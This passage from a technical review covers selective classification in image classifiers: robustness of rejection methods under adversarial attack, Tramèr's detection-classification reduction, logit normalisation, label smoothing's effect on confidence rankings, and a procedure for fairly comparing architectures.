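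CCAT's claim to resist larger perturbations holds on MNIST, where the networks had trained with changes of up to 0.3. It does not hold on CIFAR-10, where CCAT does worse than the simple threshold at both perturbation sizes. When rejecting a slightly perturbed image counts as an error, the attacks succeed on every image. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse result to their use of stronger attacks than those in the original paper. This comparison does not test CCAT's claims for other measures of perturbation size.

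Pang and colleagues' method performs about as well as the simple threshold. The test used 1,000 images per dataset, so each error rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the differences between these two methods on CIFAR-10.

CPR does best in all four columns, but its designers also designed the attacks. Its search adds ten forward and backward passes per CIFAR-10 image. CPR also does worse when rejections after large changes are penalized substantially. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, Chen and colleagues used a rejection penalty proportional to the square of the remaining distance to the limit. With this penalty, CPR's total robust loss was 0.133, compared with 0.097 for adversarial training with a softmax threshold.

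*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) makes a broader claim for adversarial training. It compared robust and ordinary networks and found that the robust ones tended to be less overconfident, and that their confidence could help reject errors on both clean and attacked images. Reducing overconfidence improves calibration, but it need not improve how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. Sournac and colleagues found that training methods with higher accuracy under attack sometimes ranked errors worse. This qualifies the 2022 finding but doesn't refute it, because their study has no ordinary network as a baseline. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* also warns that robust models seem to overfit the attacks used in their training.

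### Checking a claim with Tramèr's reduction

A theorem makes it possible to check a claim about rejection without attacking the system. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows, in its central theorem, how to use a selective classifier to build one that never abstains. The new classifier's robust error at distance $\varepsilon/2$ is no higher than the selective classifier's robust error with rejection at distance $\varepsilon$.

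The construction works as follows. An attacker moves an image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, to $\hat{x}$.

1. Run the selective classifier on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it abstains, search within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that it accepts, and return the class of that input. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the selective classifier is robust on $x$, which means that it classifies $x$ correctly and accepts no wrong answer within $\varepsilon$. Any answer in step 1 is then correct. The search in step 2 must succeed, because $x$ itself is an accepted input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. Any accepted input it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from $x$, so its class is correct.

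A reverse theorem shows how to turn a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a selective classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The selective classifier rejects an input if the original classifier gives a different label to any point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. CPR approximates the search for such a point. The theorem's construction may reject more clean images, because it guarantees correct answers only on those where the original classifier was robust.

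For a deep network, finding an accepted input in step 2 can be an intractable optimisation problem, so the theorem does not provide a usable classifier. It also does not prove that a surprising claim is false, since more computation at test time might make classifiers more robust. Tramèr doubts that it would, because the available evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power, and the construction needs no additional data. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones.

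To check a published result, first find the robust accuracy with rejection at $\varepsilon$, which is 1 minus the robust error. If the paper gives only separate error rates, a cautious estimate is

$$
1 - (\text{clean error} + \text{clean inputs rejected} + \text{attacked inputs missed}).
$$

Evaluators can then compare this figure with the best robust accuracy of an ordinary classifier at $\varepsilon/2$, on the same dataset and with the same distance measure. A much higher figure would imply a breakthrough in robust classification, but a weak attack is a more likely explanation.

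Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claimed robustness of 12 of them exceeded that of the best classifiers of the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, rejected 20% of clean images and missed 19% of attacked ones, so its robust accuracy with rejection was at least 56%. The best classifier reached 10% at half the distance. Lee and colleagues claimed at least 81% for their Mahalanobis distance detector with changes of up to 20 levels, while the best classifier reached 59% at ten. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them.

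By contrast, results from studies that prove robustness mathematically closely fit the halved distance. A classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to four levels, and a selective classifier had 37% against perturbations of up to eight.

The better of Chen and colleagues' two CPR systems on CIFAR-10 also passes, because its robust accuracy with rejection at eight levels is 57.1%, well below the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best classifier at four. Passing removes one reason for suspicion but does not show that the attacks were strong enough. The classifiers in Tramèr's comparison date from 2019 to 2021, so checking a new claim requires current ones. The reduction also does not cover an attacker who scrambles the ranking or provokes rejections.

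### Gaps in the benchmarks

A limited search for benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 found none that tests the methods of FD-Shifts or of Pugnana and colleagues under adaptive attack. Sournac and colleagues come closest, but they compare training methods rather than ways of deciding when to abstain.

Some of the methods in the large benchmarks have been tested against the 2021 attack on confidence rankings. Softmax response, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SelectiveNet all failed. The attack takes a single gradient step, and Galil and El-Yaniv expect a multi-step version to do more damage, so these results may understate how vulnerable all four methods are.

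There are no comparable figures for Deep Gamblers, Self-Adaptive Training, ConfidNet, REG or SELE, or for the logit margin and the Δ scores, which did well under some ordinary shifts. The logit margin uses the same logits as the softmax response, so an attack on one would probably affect the other, but the size of the effect is unknown. The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features rather than its logits, and the doubtful 81% claim does not replace an adaptive test.

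It is also unknown how often an attacker could make an ensemble or a dropout network reject a correct answer, or how much an attack would change coverage and selective risk at thresholds set on clean data. Until someone measures these effects, a method's rank on ordinary or shifted inputs is not evidence of its rank under attack.

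## Comparing architectures and finding why they differ

Most benchmarks of abstention methods use one network architecture per dataset, and most studies of architectures use softmax response as the only confidence score. With either design, researchers can mistake a quirk of one method-architecture pairing for a property of the method or the network. Two ImageNet classifiers tested by Cattelan and Silva illustrate this. The table gives their normalised AURC, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one.

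| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL (85.6% accurate) | VGG-16 (71.6% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |

The logit margin is far better than softmax response on EfficientNet-V2-XL but slightly worse on VGG-16, so a comparison of the two methods depends on the network. A comparison of the two networks also depends on the method. With softmax response, VGG-16 is much better at ranking its errors, but with the logit margin the networks are nearly level.

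A comparison can also go wrong by changing two things at once. Galil and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout on 11 ImageNet networks and found that it lowered failure AUROC on all of them, including a drop from 86.6% to 85.0% on VGG-16. But they ranked the dropout predictions by entropy and the ordinary ones by softmax response. In Cattelan and Silva's results for VGG-16, using entropy without dropout lowers failure AUROC from 86.6% to 85.6%. The switch to entropy may therefore account for more than half of the drop.

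### 523 classifiers with one score

In the largest architecture study, Galil and colleagues took 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from two public software libraries and ranked each classifier's predictions by softmax response. Failure AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy while answering 47% of the images, and 95% while answering 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL reached neither accuracy target at any coverage. No network other than a vision transformer could answer more than 30% of the images at 99% accuracy.

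More training data does not explain this lead. Plex L, a large transformer designed for good uncertainty estimates, was trained on four billion images and has a failure AUROC of 87.7%. ViT-L/16-384 is smaller and was trained on far fewer images, but reaches 88.5%. Eighteen transformers pretrained on this smaller dataset beat Plex L, including two with only 22 million and 36 million parameters.

Published networks differ in many ways, so Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one training technique. Distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of a "teacher" network, almost always raised failure AUROC and had the largest median benefit of the techniques they compared. Pretraining on a larger image collection slightly lowered failure AUROC in most of their pairs, but in a separate set of eight transformer pairs it raised failure AUROC by only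 0.16 percentage points.

Comparisons within a family of architectures gave no general rule about accuracy. The table shows the rank correlation between accuracy and failure AUROC.

| Family | Networks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, successful recipes | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 |
| XCiT, not distilled | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |
| ResNeXt | 7 | −0.96 |

The correlation over all 523 networks is almost zero, even though groups of them show strong trends in opposite directions. Distillation reverses the trend in XCiT, another family of transformers.

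The relation between ranking and calibration also changes sign between architectures. Over all the networks, failure AUROC and expected calibration error have a correlation of −0.44, so networks that rank well tend to be better calibrated. The correlation is −0.74 among the 33 ResNets but 0.76 among the undistilled XCiTs, so choosing one of these XCiTs for its calibration would probably give one that ranks relatively poorly.

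All these results describe a network together with its softmax response, so they do not show whether the weak networks lack information about their errors or whether softmax response fails to extract it.

### Normalising the logits

Cattelan and Silva tested this on 84 trained ImageNet classifiers, including EfficientNet-V2-XL and others that Galil and colleagues had highlighted. They left the networks unchanged and tried more than 20 ways of computing a confidence score from the logits. The most successful was the largest logit after centring and normalisation:

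$$
s(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\left(\sum_{k=1}^{C}|z_k-\mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}z_k.
$$

The denominator is the $p$-norm of the centred logits. When $p$ is large, the norm depends mostly on the largest logits. The score is at most 1 but isn't a probability.

For example, suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives most of them a logit of zero.

| Input | Logits | Softmax response | Normalised score, $p=5$ |
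|---|---|---|---|
| One clear winner | 6 and 999 zeros | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Two close rivals | 9, 8.5 and 998 zeros | 0.58 | 0.89 |

On the input with one clear winner, the winning class contributes $e^6 \approx 403$ to the softmax denominator, and the other 999 classes, whose logits are zero, add 999. Softmax response is therefore only 0.29, even though no other class is close. For the input with two close rivals, centring gives logits of about 8.98 and 8.48, with the rest near zero. Their 5-norm is about 10.05, so the score is 8.98/10.05 ≈ 0.89. Normalisation ranks the input with one clear winner above this one, and softmax response reverses that order.

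To choose $p$, Cattelan and Silva set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and picked the whole number up to 10 that gave the lowest AURC. They tested on the other 45,000 images and repeated the procedure over ten random splits. If the normalised score was no better than softmax response, they kept softmax response. The method also works when an operator can see only the softmax outputs, because taking their logarithms and centring the result recovers the centred logits.

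Normalised AURC improved by more than 0.01 for 58 of the 84 classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose error rate had never fallen below 5%, could now classify 55.3% of the images with a 2% error rate. Several other networks improved almost as much.

| Network | Accuracy | AURC, softmax response | AURC, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | 82.8% | 0.081 | 0.041 |
| RegNetY-8GF | 82.8% | 0.052 | 0.041 |
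| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.070 | 0.034 |
| EfficientNet-V2-L | 85.8% | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Much of the apparent difference between architectures came from how well softmax response suited them. The ResNeXt and the RegNet have the same accuracy, but with softmax response the ResNeXt's AURC is more than 50% higher than the RegNet's. After tuning, their AURCs are almost identical. Across all 84 networks, tuning made the ranking by AURC almost the same as the ranking by accuracy. It did the same for the ranking by the coverage each network could reach at a fixed selective accuracy, so the result does not depend only on the errors at high coverage, where accuracy dominates the AURC.

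After tuning, more accurate networks still tend to rank better, with a lower normalised AURC. But at a given accuracy, normalised AURC varies much less between networks than it did before tuning.

On ImageNet, tuning with 500 labelled images, or half an image per class, was almost enough to get the best result. Using a fixed $p$ of 5 or 6 for every network gave about 99% of the average gain. That average counts every gain below 0.01, including any loss, as zero, so it applies only if an operator notices when the new score is worse and returns to softmax response.

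### The same correction on shifted photographs

To test whether the gains persist under a shift, Cattelan and Silva kept the settings chosen on ordinary images. They tested the networks on ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. Networks that gained on ordinary images gained similar amounts on ImageNetV2.

In their results, a ResNet-50 is 80.84% accurate on ordinary images. The table gives its coverage on shifted images, meaning the share it can answer with the same accuracy. The last row follows from the accuracies.

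| | Corruption level 2 | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering everything | 58.9% | 69.8% |
| Coverage with softmax response | 52.3% | 76.2% |
| Coverage with the temperature tuned for AURC | 55.9% | 76.2% |
| Coverage with normalised logits | 58.6% | 78.7% |
| Coverage with a perfect ranking | 72.9% | 86.3% |

Normalisation recovers a useful part of the lost coverage, but the ranking is still far from perfect. These coverages again use thresholds set on the shifted images.

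Normalised AURC became worse under shift for every network. Cattelan and Silva attribute this to the drop in accuracy, because the shifted results follow the same relation between accuracy and normalised AURC that holds across networks on ordinary images. They conclude that selective classification is robust to shift in the sense that it degrades no more than expected from the lower accuracy. This robustness is limited, because users still get a poorer ranking as well as more errors under shift. The evidence for corrupted images also comes from only six networks.

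### How a training recipe can spoil the ranking

Cattelan and Silva first suspected overconfidence. Training can keep lowering the loss on correctly classified images by making all the logits larger, and they expected very large logits to mark regions where the network had overfitted. But networks that gave many predictions a softmax response above 0.999 usually ranked their errors well, and the networks that gained from tuning tended to be underconfident.

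Underconfidence does harm when a network leaves too much probability on classes that have no real chance of being right, as in the example with 999 zeros. In an EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and below together contributed about twice as much to the softmax denominator as the runner-up. Softmax response then depends heavily on small differences among hundreds of irrelevant logits. Temperature tuning cut these classes' combined contribution to 0.5% of the runner-up's, and normalisation cut it to 2.4%. The logit margin ignores them. All three corrections help the same networks because they all reduce or remove the influence of these classes.

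Normalisation still has an advantage over a low temperature. Centring leaves most of the irrelevant logits near zero, so raising them to the power $p$ makes them negligible. A temperature low enough to have the same effect may also suppress the third- or fourth-ranked class, which could be a plausible alternative.

Label smoothing is a likely source of this underconfidence. It takes a share $\alpha$ (the smoothing strength) of the target from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all $C$ classes. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It*, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that label smoothing consistently worsened selective classification across a range of large tasks and architectures. They use the gradients to trace the harm to its effect on the largest logit.

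1. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient for the logit of class $k$ is $\sigma_k$ minus the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.
2. Smoothing changes these targets to $1-\alpha+\alpha/C$ and $\alpha/C$.
3. If the network's prediction matches the label, smoothing therefore adds a downward push of $\alpha(1-1/C)$ on the winning logit. If it doesn't match, smoothing adds an upward push of $\alpha/C$.
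4. For a prediction with a chance $q$ of being right, the average extra push is downward and equals $\alpha(q-1/C)$.

With 1,000 classes and $\alpha=0.1$, smoothing's downward push on the winning logit is 0.090 for a prediction that is right 90% of the time and 0.050 for one that is right half the time. The push is strongest for the predictions most likely to be right.

A network that fitted the softened targets perfectly would still rank its predictions correctly, because the ideal output, $(1-\alpha)q+\alpha/C$, rises with $q$. But smoothing narrows the gaps between the most trusted predictions, so a small estimation error can reverse their order. If two predictions have chances of 0.99 and 0.999 of being right, the log-odds of their ideal outputs differ by 2.3 without smoothing. With smoothing, the outputs are 0.891 and 0.899, and their log-odds differ by only 0.09.

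Xia and colleagues also found that normalising the logits after training recovers the lost performance. Normalisation may help because it separates inputs whose winning logits have the same lead over the runner-up. Suppose two inputs have winning and runner-up logits of (10, 8) and (4, 2), with all other logits near zero. The winner leads by 2 in both cases, but the normalised score depends on the ratio of the runner-up to the winner. This ratio is 0.8 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so normalisation ranks the second higher. If smoothing has lowered the winning logit most on easy inputs, then the input with the smaller winning logit is probably the easier of two with the same lead.

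Some model families in Cattelan and Silva's results also suggest that the training recipe contributes to the differences. The MNASNet networks, for example, share a design and differ mainly in layer width.

| Network | Accuracy | Normalised AURC, softmax response | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNASNet 0.5 | 67.8% | 0.224 | 0.201 |
| MNASNet 0.75 | 71.2% | 0.306 | 0.197 |
| MNASNet 1.0 | 73.5% | 0.183 | 0.183 |
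| MNASNet 1.3 | 76.5% | 0.327 | 0.183 |

Width is unlikely to explain why the ranking gets worse, then much better, then worse again. Different training recipes for the published weights are a more plausible cause, and the jumps disappear after tuning. Within such a family, a correlation between size and ranking quality would mostly reflect which recipe was used for each size. This may explain some of the contradictory family trends in the 523-network study.

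### The successful transformers and distillation

Vision transformers show the effect of the training recipe more directly, because researchers have trained the same architectures in several ways. Of the seven recipes that Galil and colleagues tabulate, only three produced transformers with outstanding failure AUROC.

Galil and colleagues rule out several explanations. Pretraining does not explain the difference, because one successful recipe did not use it and one unsuccessful recipe did. Successful and unsuccessful recipes also share an optimizer. If their table is right, label smoothing cannot be the whole explanation either, because the table lists a smoothing strength of 0.1 for all three successful recipes and no smoothing for one of the unsuccessful ones. The only explanation they have left is batch size. The successful recipes used batches of 4,096 images and the others at most 2,048,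 but Galil and colleagues doubt that this difference is large enough.

Other settings in their table could explain the difference. Only the three successful recipes used dropout, and only the four unsuccessful ones used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. The length of the warm-up period at the start of training also separates the two groups. Galil and colleagues dismiss advanced augmentations as an explanation because some successful recipes did without them. That shows that such augmentations are not needed for a good ranking, but they could still worsen the ranking in the other recipes. Harm from CutMix would fit Cattelan and Silva's suspicion of techniques that soften the labels. However, with only seven recipes and more than 20 listed settings, a few settings could separate the groups by chance.

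Cattelan and Silva's tables include two architectures, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, trained with a recipe from each group. The successful recipe used SAM, an optimizer designed to find weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The next table shows the results for ViT-B/32.

| Recipe for ViT-B/32 | Accuracy | Normalised AURC, softmax response | After tuning | AURC, softmax response | After tuning |
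|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchvision library | 76.0% | 0.228 | 0.172 | 0.079 | 0.067 |
| SAM | 73.7% | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.076 | 0.076 |

With softmax response, the SAM network has the better AURC although it makes more errors. After tuning, the two networks rank their errors about equally well, and the torchvision network has the better AURC because it is more accurate. In this pair, the advantage of the SAM recipe was that its softmax response did not need tuning. The AURC order of the two ViT-B/16 networks also reverses after tuning.

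Distillation's benefit is harder to explain, because in the matched pairs of Galil and colleagues it improved ranking and calibration even when the teacher was much worse at both. They also examined a method that prunes a network by removing some of its parts, then trains the smaller network with the original as its teacher. The pruned networks outperformed their teachers. Pruning without distillation brought no improvement, so the benefit probably came from the distillation. Distilling from a different network tended to improve both ranking and calibration, while distilling from the network's own original version seemed to improve only one.

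A teacher's outputs are also soft labels, so distillation's benefit seems to conflict with the case against soft labels. The difference may be that a teacher softens labels unevenly. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on an easy image and 0.6 on a hard one, it lowers the target by 0.01 and 0.4. The extra downward push on the winning logit is then greatest for hard images, the reverse of what happens with label smoothing. Neither study tests this idea. Galil and colleagues measured distillation's benefit with softmax response, so it is also unknown how much of it would remain if both models in each pair had a tuned score.

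### Breaking down the gap to a perfect ranking

A network may fall short for reasons other than its score. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot try to separate these reasons. At each coverage $c$, they subtract the selective accuracy from what a perfect ranking of the same predictions would achieve. The difference, $\Delta(c)$, is the selective classification gap, and its area over all coverages is the excess AURC. They bound the measured gap by five terms:

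$$
\hat\Delta(c) \le B(c)+A(c)+R(c)+S(c)+M(c).
$$

| Term | Source of the gap | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes term, $B(c)$ | The input does not determine the label | A photograph so blurred that experts split 70 to 30 between dog and wolf | Repeated labelling, losses that tolerate noise |
| Approximation term, $A(c)$ | The classifier is worse than the best possible one | A small network mislabels a sharp photograph of a wolf | A larger network, or distillation from one |
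| Ranking term, $R(c)$ | The score accepts the wrong inputs | Wolf predictions, 60% right, rank above bear predictions, 99% right | Ensembles, or scores that use the network's features |
| Statistical term, $S(c)$ | The test set is finite | With 400 accepted images and a true accuracy of 95%, measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.1 points | More validation data |
| Miscellaneous term, $M(c)$ | Incomplete training or a shift in the inputs | Photographs from a new camera | Adaptation to the new source |

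Rabanser and Papernot call this an error budget, but the terms are not separate shares of the gap. Suppose a classifier receives 100 images. It is always right on 60 of them. Another 20 are ambiguous, and it gets 70% of those right, which is the best anyone could do. The last 20 are clear, but it gets only 20% of them right. Its accuracy is 78%, so a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy at 60% coverage.

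Now suppose its confidence score accepts 40, 10 and 10 images from the three groups. Of these 60 answers, 49 are right, which leaves a gap of 18.3 points. The ambiguous images contribute 5 points to the Bayes term, and the clear ones contribute 13.3 to the approximation term. These two terms account for the whole gap, but the ranking term is also 18.3 points, since accepting the 60 easy images would have avoided every error. The bound therefore counts each error twice and adds up to 36.7 points. The terms are better read as possible remedies, because a better classifier and a better ranking could remove some of the same errors. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms can interact.

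Their printed formula for the approximation term also needs a correction, because it compares the chance that the prediction is right with the probability of one fixed class. If a classifier always predicts that class, and the class has a probability of 0.1, the term is zero although 90% of the predictions are wrong, so the bound fails. The calculation above instead uses the best possible classifier's chance of being right, which matches their description of the term and makes the bound hold.

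Rabanser and Papernot varied one source of error at a time. They trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models. The larger networks came closer to the perfect curve. To study ambiguity, Rabanser and Papernot used versions of the CIFAR datasets with additional human labels. Selective accuracy was lower on the images whose labels people disagreed about most.

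Rabanser and Papernot then compared four methods on each CIFAR-100 network: softmax response, softmax response with temperature scaling, Self-Adaptive Training, and an ensemble of five networks. Temperature scaling consistently reduced the calibration error but left excess AURC largely unchanged. Self-Adaptive Training slightly reduced both, and the ensembles reduced excess AURC most. They conclude that only methods that can reorder the predictions make a real difference.

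The excess AURC result for ensembles doesn't by itself show that they rank predictions better, because excess AURC also depends on accuracy. If averaging lowers the error rate from 25% to 22% and normalised AURC stays at 0.2, excess AURC still drops from 0.043 to 0.039, a reduction of about 10% with no improvement in ranking. Showing that ensembles rank predictions better would require comparing normalised AURC or failure AUROC.

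The same caution applies to their results under shift. The gap widened as they rotated, sheared or moved a simple set of points, as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily, and when a tumour classifier received scans from a new hospital. But lower accuracy alone can widen the gap. At the highest corruption level in Cattelan and Silva's study, the ResNet-50's excess AURC would double even if its normalised AURC stayed the same.

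### Two findings about temperature scaling

Galil and colleagues report that temperature scaling usually improves ranking, often greatly, whereas Rabanser and Papernot find that it hardly matters. Both results can be right, because the effect depends on the network and on how the researcher chooses the temperature. Cattelan and Silva's results include both patterns. The table gives normalised AURC for two networks and the average gain across all 84.

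| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG-16 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| Temperature chosen for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| Temperature chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Maximum normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

Galil and colleagues found that networks whose ranking improved usually had a temperature below 1, and that ranking tended to get worse with a temperature above 1. Calibration sets a low temperature when a network is underconfident, which is also when irrelevant classes distort the softmax response. The CIFAR-100 networks were probably more like VGG-16. If they were overconfident, calibration would have set a temperature above 1, which is unlikely to improve ranking. They also had only 100 classes, so there were fewer irrelevant classes to receive probability.

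Choosing the temperature for calibration recovers only about half of the average gain from normalisation. This may be why Galil and colleagues found much the same order among families after temperature scaling. The temperature that is best for ranking can also be poor for calibration. Across the 84 networks, the average calibration error of the softmax response was 0.131. It fell to 0.030 with the temperature chosen for calibration, but only to 0.104 with the one chosen for AURC.

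Rabanser and Papernot are right that a good ranking needs more than calibration. Cattelan and Silva's results show that, for many networks, the logits already contain the information needed to improve the ranking, so these networks don't need an ensemble or additional features to do so.

### Newer pretrained models

The two large studies include few of the pretrained models in use today, but later work suggests that the same problem affects those models. In Heng and Soh's tests, a ResNet-50 had a better normalised AURC than the newer EVA and CLIP when all three used softmax response as the confidence score. When each network used the confidence score that worked best for it, the ResNet-50 came last.

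This also affects the interpretation of the comparison of satellite-image encoders by Lehmann and colleagues, who did not tune a ranking score for each encoder. Without that tuning, the geospatial models' high-confidence errors are stronger evidence for being wary of those models' confidence values than for concluding which encoder can best identify its errors.

### A procedure for comparing architectures

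A fair comparison should separate the network from its score, its accuracy and its training recipe.

1. Tune the score for every network. Give each one the same held-out images and the same options, including ordinary softmax response, a temperature chosen for AURC, the logit margin and normalised logits. Report the results before and after tuning. If two networks differ only before tuning, an operator can fix the problem without retraining.
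2. Match accuracy. Compare networks whose accuracies are within about half a percentage point, or plot normalised AURC against accuracy and look for networks that lie off the trend. Stopping the better network early to match the weaker one would change its recipe and could change its ranking.
3. Vary the recipe separately from the architecture. Train each architecture with each recipe, using several random seeds. Two architectures, two recipes and three seeds take 12 training runs. If one recipe is better by a similar amount on both architectures, the recipe explains the difference. If its benefit appears on only one, the result belongs to that combination.
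4. Change one part of the recipe at a time. Label smoothing, CutMix, distillation, dropout and batch size are good candidates to start with.
5. Freeze the tuned scores and compare the networks on ordinary and shifted inputs. Report accuracy, normalised AURC, and the coverage and selective risk at thresholds set before the shift.

The third step requires the most computation, and neither large study carries it out in full. Both rely mainly on published weights, usually with one trained copy of each network. Cattelan and Silva repeatedly split the test images, which shows how precisely they measured each copy but not how much the results would change with another training run. Someone who only has to choose among published networks can skip the retraining and still make the other comparisons. Those comparisons will identify the best available network but won't show whether its architecture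 is the reason.
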